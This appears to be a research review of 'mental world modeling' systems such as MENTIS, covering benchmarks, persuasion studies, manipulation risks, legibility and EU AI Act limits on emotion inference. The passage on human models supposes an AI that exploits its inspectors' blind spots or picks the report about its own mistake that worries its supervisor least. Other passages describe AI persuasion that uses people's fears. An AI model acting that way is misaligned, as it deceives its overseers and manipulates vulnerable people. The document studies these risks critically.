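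MENTIS seems to have a similar problem. In both cases the system is given the action, and the harder part is predicting its effect on something else, whether a piece of fruit or a roommate. This makes it plausible that transitions limit MENTIS, but it doesn't show whether they limit it more than parsing does. The physical models start from a true image of the scene, so WorldOracle has no equivalent of the parser leaving out Lisa's rule.

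The drop over longer recordings suggests that Menti-Bench leaves out an important source of error. MENTIS simulates only one step, so its errors have no time to build up, and the 3.5 points could greatly understate how much transitions would matter in a longer simulation. Fei and Zhao give the example of a promise made in the morning, which changes what counts as a betrayal by evening. A simulator that missed the promise would also misjudge everything that depended on it.

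### Proposed remedies

Fei and Zhao would first replace prompted transitions with ones that a model learns from data. There is some evidence that this works outside social scenes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) presents language models that learned to simulate the environments in which AI agents work from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains. They simulated these environments better than the frontier models of June 2026, and agents that practiced in the simulations improved more than agents that trained only in the real environments.

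Such recordings show what the environment did next. For people's minds, the closest equivalent is the 2,688 gold futures in Menti-Bench. That set is much smaller, and Fei and Zhao ask others to keep it out of training data so that the test stays useful. A learned model would therefore need new data. They suggest adding indirect evidence, such as people's explanations and later behavior. For example, if Lisa refuses to lend Amy anything the next day, she was probably more annoyed than she looked.

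WorldOracle suggests that the data should also include failures. Duan and colleagues included failed or clumsy attempts in about 20 percent of the segments they collected for training, so that models would learn what mistakes lead to. A social equivalent would need apologies that make things worse and polite requests that people refuse, because otherwise a model might learn that asking politely always works.

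Fei and Zhao want to keep physical and mental predictions separate so that researchers can check each one. They support this with the 6.4 points that MENTIS lost when it predicted the two transitions independently, but that result shows the value of connecting the two predictions. A learned system could keep them separate for inspection and still give the physical outcome to the mental predictor. This would also avoid the impossible futures in the example of Bob's keys.

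Mental World Modeling proposes judging a learned model by how much of the 3.5-point gain it recovers. This makes the leakage check more urgent, because a model that predicted Lisa's reaction perfectly could still fall short of the full gain if part of it came from hints from the annotators.

Their second proposal is to use pairs of scenes that differ in a single mental fact. In one version of Amy's scene, Lisa thinks the painting is finished. In the other, she knows it isn't and drops the bag there anyway. The room and Amy's request are identical. In the first version, the request corrects Lisa's mistake, so her belief should change. In the second, she learns nothing new from it, so the simulation should change something else, perhaps her mood. A model that predicts the same reaction both times isn't using the belief. An advantage for training is that annotators only need to agree on how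 the two reactions differ, which is probably easier than agreeing on exactly what Lisa feels.

The third proposal addresses errors that pass from one stage to the next. A stage could report low confidence, rerun the parser on the scene, or compare a simulated future with what the target can observe. These checks should work well for contradictions, such as a future in which Lisa has moved the bag and is also refusing to move it. They would work less well for the missing rule, because a parser that overlooks a fact won't necessarily report low confidence, and the harmless future that follows from the omission looks consistent. Several independent readings of the same story might catch the omission if at least one included the fact that Lisa wants people to ask first.

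## Uses, risks and inspection of a system that models people's minds

Reading each story several times would add model calls to a system that already needs about 16 to 21 for one decision. Fei and Zhao don't recommend paying that price everywhere. They consider mental modeling most valuable when three conditions hold together:

- the person sees or knows less than the whole scene;
- what the person believes, wants or feels changes which action is right;
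- the action has a social meaning as well as a physical effect.

When a robot finds a patient's medicine bottle in the wrong place, the right way to help depends on what the patient knows, and she may not have noticed the robot. If it puts the bottle back without a word, she may conclude that it doesn't trust her with her own medicine. The robot doesn't need to model beliefs to close its gripper around a cup, because the fingers should close the same way whatever anyone in the room believes. But handing the cup to someone is a social act, which that person might find helpful, intrusive or rude.

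Fei and Zhao define the value of mental information as a difference between two expected benefits. One is the benefit of the best action chosen with knowledge of the joint state, and the other is the benefit of the best action chosen from the physical state alone. For the gripper, the difference is close to zero. For the bottle, it depends on the stakes, which are invented here:

| Robot's action | Patient knows why the bottle has to move (70%) | Patient doesn't know (30%) |
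|---|---|---|
| Move it silently | 10 | −20 |
| Explain first | 8 | 8 |

A robot that can't tell what the patient knows should always explain, because explaining is worth 8, while moving the bottle silently is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A robot that can always tell what she knows can skip the explanation when she doesn't need it, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 on average. Perfect information about what she knows therefore adds 1.4.

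Real inferences are less reliable. If the robot is right about the patient 90 percent of the time and acts on its guess, the average falls to 8.4. At 80 percent it falls to 7.4, which is worse than the result for a robot that has no mental model and always explains. This supports Fei and Zhao's view that the strongest use in care is a conservative one, in which the system asks or hands over to a person when it is unsure about distress or consent. It also shows that a simple rule of courtesy can provide most of the benefit.

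Tutoring is another proposed use. A student's wrong answer might come from a missing concept, low confidence or frustration. A corrected solution helps a confused student but may discourage an anxious one who already understands the concept.

### Does knowing a person make an AI more persuasive?

Fei and Zhao concede that a model of what someone believes and fears can be used to manipulate them as well as help them. If the robot's model shows that the patient is afraid of going back to the hospital, the robot can reassure her or use the fear to make her agree to something. Fei and Zhao rule out persuasion that exploits inferred vulnerabilities, covert influence, and the surveillance of employees or students. How much a mental model adds to the danger of manipulation depends on how much more persuasive AI systems are when they have information about the person.

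Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, people's odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than when they debated a human who did not have it.

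That comparison changes both the debater and the information. Isolating the effect of the personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with the six facts to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that this difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, replaced that result because of a calculation error. The odds were 48.7 percent higher with the facts, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, and the p-value is 0.07. The study is therefore compatible with either no benefit from personal data or a very large one.

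A much larger study found a small benefit from personalization. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version of it added more than 1 point. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved opinions. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

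*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalization as conflicting. They may conflict partly because the studies gave the models different kinds of information about people. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 demographic facts, which are weak evidence of what a person thinks about an issue such as school uniforms. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models something closer to a mental state, the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it in the person's own words, but the gain from personalization was still small.

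The experiment closest to MWM is in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), by Moore, Cooper and colleagues. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, each proposal affects the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

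Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target initially prefers C, would switch to A after learning two particular facts, and would choose B after learning everything. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, which requires knowing what the target already knows and values. In some games the persuader sees this information, and in others it has to ask for it. The table shows the success rates of OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders, in percent.

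| Target | o3, mind hidden | o3, mind revealed | People, mind hidden | People, mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that responds only to relevant facts | 6 | 65 | 29 | 22 |
| People playing assigned values | 51 | 66 | 34 | 35 |
| People with their own preferences | 43 | 94 | 37 | 54 |

o3 almost always failed with the bot until it could see the target's mental states. The benefit of seeing them is less certain with people. The rise from 51 to 66 percent isn't statistically significant. The rise from 43 to 94 percent comes from only 23 and 18 games, and it is no longer significant under looser rules for excluding games.

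o3 did well against people without knowing their minds, and without asking much about them. It mostly gave them a lot of information. When Moore and colleagues calculated how the bot would have reacted to o3's conversations with the role-players, the messages o3 wrote without seeing the target's mind would have won over the bot only 2 percent of the time. Persuasion also wasn't the same as harm here, because the role-players almost never chose a worse option for themselves than the bot would have chosen.

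An AI system can be a harmful persuader even without a mental model, but the bot games suggest how having one could add to the danger. o3 could use a target's beliefs and values when it had them, but it was bad at finding them out, which is the job of a mental world model. The information o3 received was accurate, though, and a system that has to guess would gain less.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the non-adaptive one on a seven-point scale. Across all conversations, including those after they were told, their opinions moved 0.57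 points further toward the chatbot's position when it adapted (95 percent interval 0.06 to 1.07).

That is a larger relative effect than Hackenburg and colleagues found, but it comes from a tiny sample. It also doesn't show that the chatbot inferred anyone's mental state correctly. The model received the measurements and the instructions together, so the instructions may have caused some of the effect. The adaptive chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might have seemed more persuasive whatever the participant felt.

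Effects in a single session may also be a poor guide to effects in daily life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment from November. But political views may be unusually hard to change, and a frightened patient who depends on a robot is more vulnerable than someone reading political arguments.

### Should AI systems model people at all?

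In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged AI safety researchers to work more on designs that don't model people. One of their reasons was that such models can make human checks on an AI system's work less reliable. Suppose an AI system designs a pill dispenser, and the engineers who inspect it usually catch 90 percent of flaws. If the system has no model of the engineers, its flaws have no special connection to their blind spots, and they will catch about the usual share. If it can predict what the engineers will notice and its training rewards their approval, it may settle on designs whose flaws they overlook. Their approval is then much weaker evidence that the dispenser works.

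MENTIS already simulates people's reactions before it chooses what to do. Such a system could therefore compare six possible reports about its own mistake and choose the one that would worry its supervisor least.

One argument for modeling people's minds is that a system can't serve people well without doing so. *Embodied AI Agents* lists a better understanding of users among the benefits of a mental world model. Fei and Zhao give examples from care. A patient may hear the same instruction as reassurance, blame or coercion. An older person may refuse a reminder because it feels like a loss of independence, and a system that didn't model the person would repeat it.

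Kumar and Garrabrant accepted that avoiding human models may make a system less useful, and wanted designs without them developed alongside designs that use them. Their position is compatible with the case for MWM if the two apply to different machines. The three conditions for using MWM also help identify where to leave it out. A gripper controller or a program that designs pill dispensers, for example, can do its main job without representing anyone's fears.

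It is largely too late to choose whether language models should model people's minds. They learn from human writing, and researchers can already read story characters' beliefs from the models' internal activity. Kumar and Garrabrant foresaw that a system could acquire a model of people without anyone building one in. Designers can still choose whether a system like MENTIS should make its model of people explicit, which would make the model easier to check but also easier to use. When Gu and colleagues gave language models a reminder of what a character knew, the models became much better at predicting that character's behavior, and a manipulator would benefit from the same improvement.

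### Can people check what the system assumed?

Fei and Zhao call legibility the strongest safeguard of their approach. They want people to be able to see, question and correct a system's assumptions about them. MENTIS saves every assumed belief and predicted consequence, so if the file records that the patient knows why her bottle moved, she or her nurse could find that line and change it.

This protects better against mistakes than against misuse. Whoever runs the system also controls the record, and a manipulator would find a list of the patient's fears useful. The record helps the patient only if she or an independent reviewer can access it and has time to read it.

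Telling people that a system is modeling them isn't enough. After Wei and colleagues disclosed the measurements, one participant said of the chatbot, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Wei and colleagues recommend a constant signal while a system is using such data, an off switch that removes both the data and the instructions to adapt, and a log of what the model received and when. The log records events that definitely happened, whereas the beliefs in a MENTIS file are only a model's inferences.

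Those inferences can be wrong, however readable they are. The paper defines two measures that would show how often this happens. One is the rate of leaked facts:

leakage rate = scenes in which the target observation contains a fact the target can't know / all scenes

Amy's scene would count as having a leak if her observation gave the exact position of the drawing board behind the bag. Each scene counts once, however many facts leak. If 45 of the 448 scenes had a leak, the rate would be about 10 percent. Fei and Zhao would also keep a separate count of the leaks that change the answer, since many leaks may be harmless.

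The other measure, which they call "right answer, wrong world", covers mistakes that the final score hides:

wrong-world rate = correct answers with a poor record / all correct answers

A language model judges each record by comparing its state, observation and transitions with the gold annotations, and a record is poor if its quality falls below a set threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol gets about 406 scenes right with MENTIS. If 100 of those had poor records, the rate of correct answers with poor records would be about 25 percent.

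Fei and Zhao report neither measure for any of the eight models. They also don't give the threshold or say how well the judge agrees with human raters. This gap is serious because they write that a system that is right for the wrong reason can't be trusted when its inputs change.

People are also least likely to find the errors behind correct answers. Suppose the record describes Lisa as furious, although nothing in the story suggests it. Amy politely asks her to move the bag, which is the correct option, so nobody has a reason to check the record. A system that kept the record for the next day would treat Lisa as hostile. Fei and Zhao could calculate both rates from the runs they have saved, although they would first have to check the judge against human ratings.

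### Privacy and the EU rule on inferring emotions

Menti-Bench raises few privacy problems because its characters are fictional. Fei and Zhao write that the same system would process sensitive information if it modeled real users. It would need to get their informed consent, use their data only for a limited purpose, collect as little as possible, and keep it for a limited time. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude already store memories about users to shape the answers they give them.

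Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines from the same month limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. Under these guidelines, a tutoring program may not use a camera to infer that a student is frustrated, but it may infer this from the wording of a typed answer.

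The Act distinguishes the physical and mental halves of a scene in nearly the same way as MWM. Under one of its recitals, detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown, isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. In an office or a school, filling in the emotion field of MENTIS from video would therefore be banned unless an exception applied.

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions" inferred from biometric data, but the ban in Article 5 mentions only emotions, so whether it also covers intentions is debatable. Neither provision mentions beliefs, so a system that infers from a video that an employee thinks the meeting has been canceled seems to fall outside both. Deleting the emotion field might not be enough to comply, though, because an entry such as "believes she is about to be humiliated" describes fear in other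 words.

Other rules do cover beliefs. Article 5 also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This ban applies whatever information the system uses. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation in ways that cause such harm. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to inferences about identifiable people and gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or health. If a care robot records that a patient refuses a treatment for religious reasons, that record gets the extra protection even if it is wrong.
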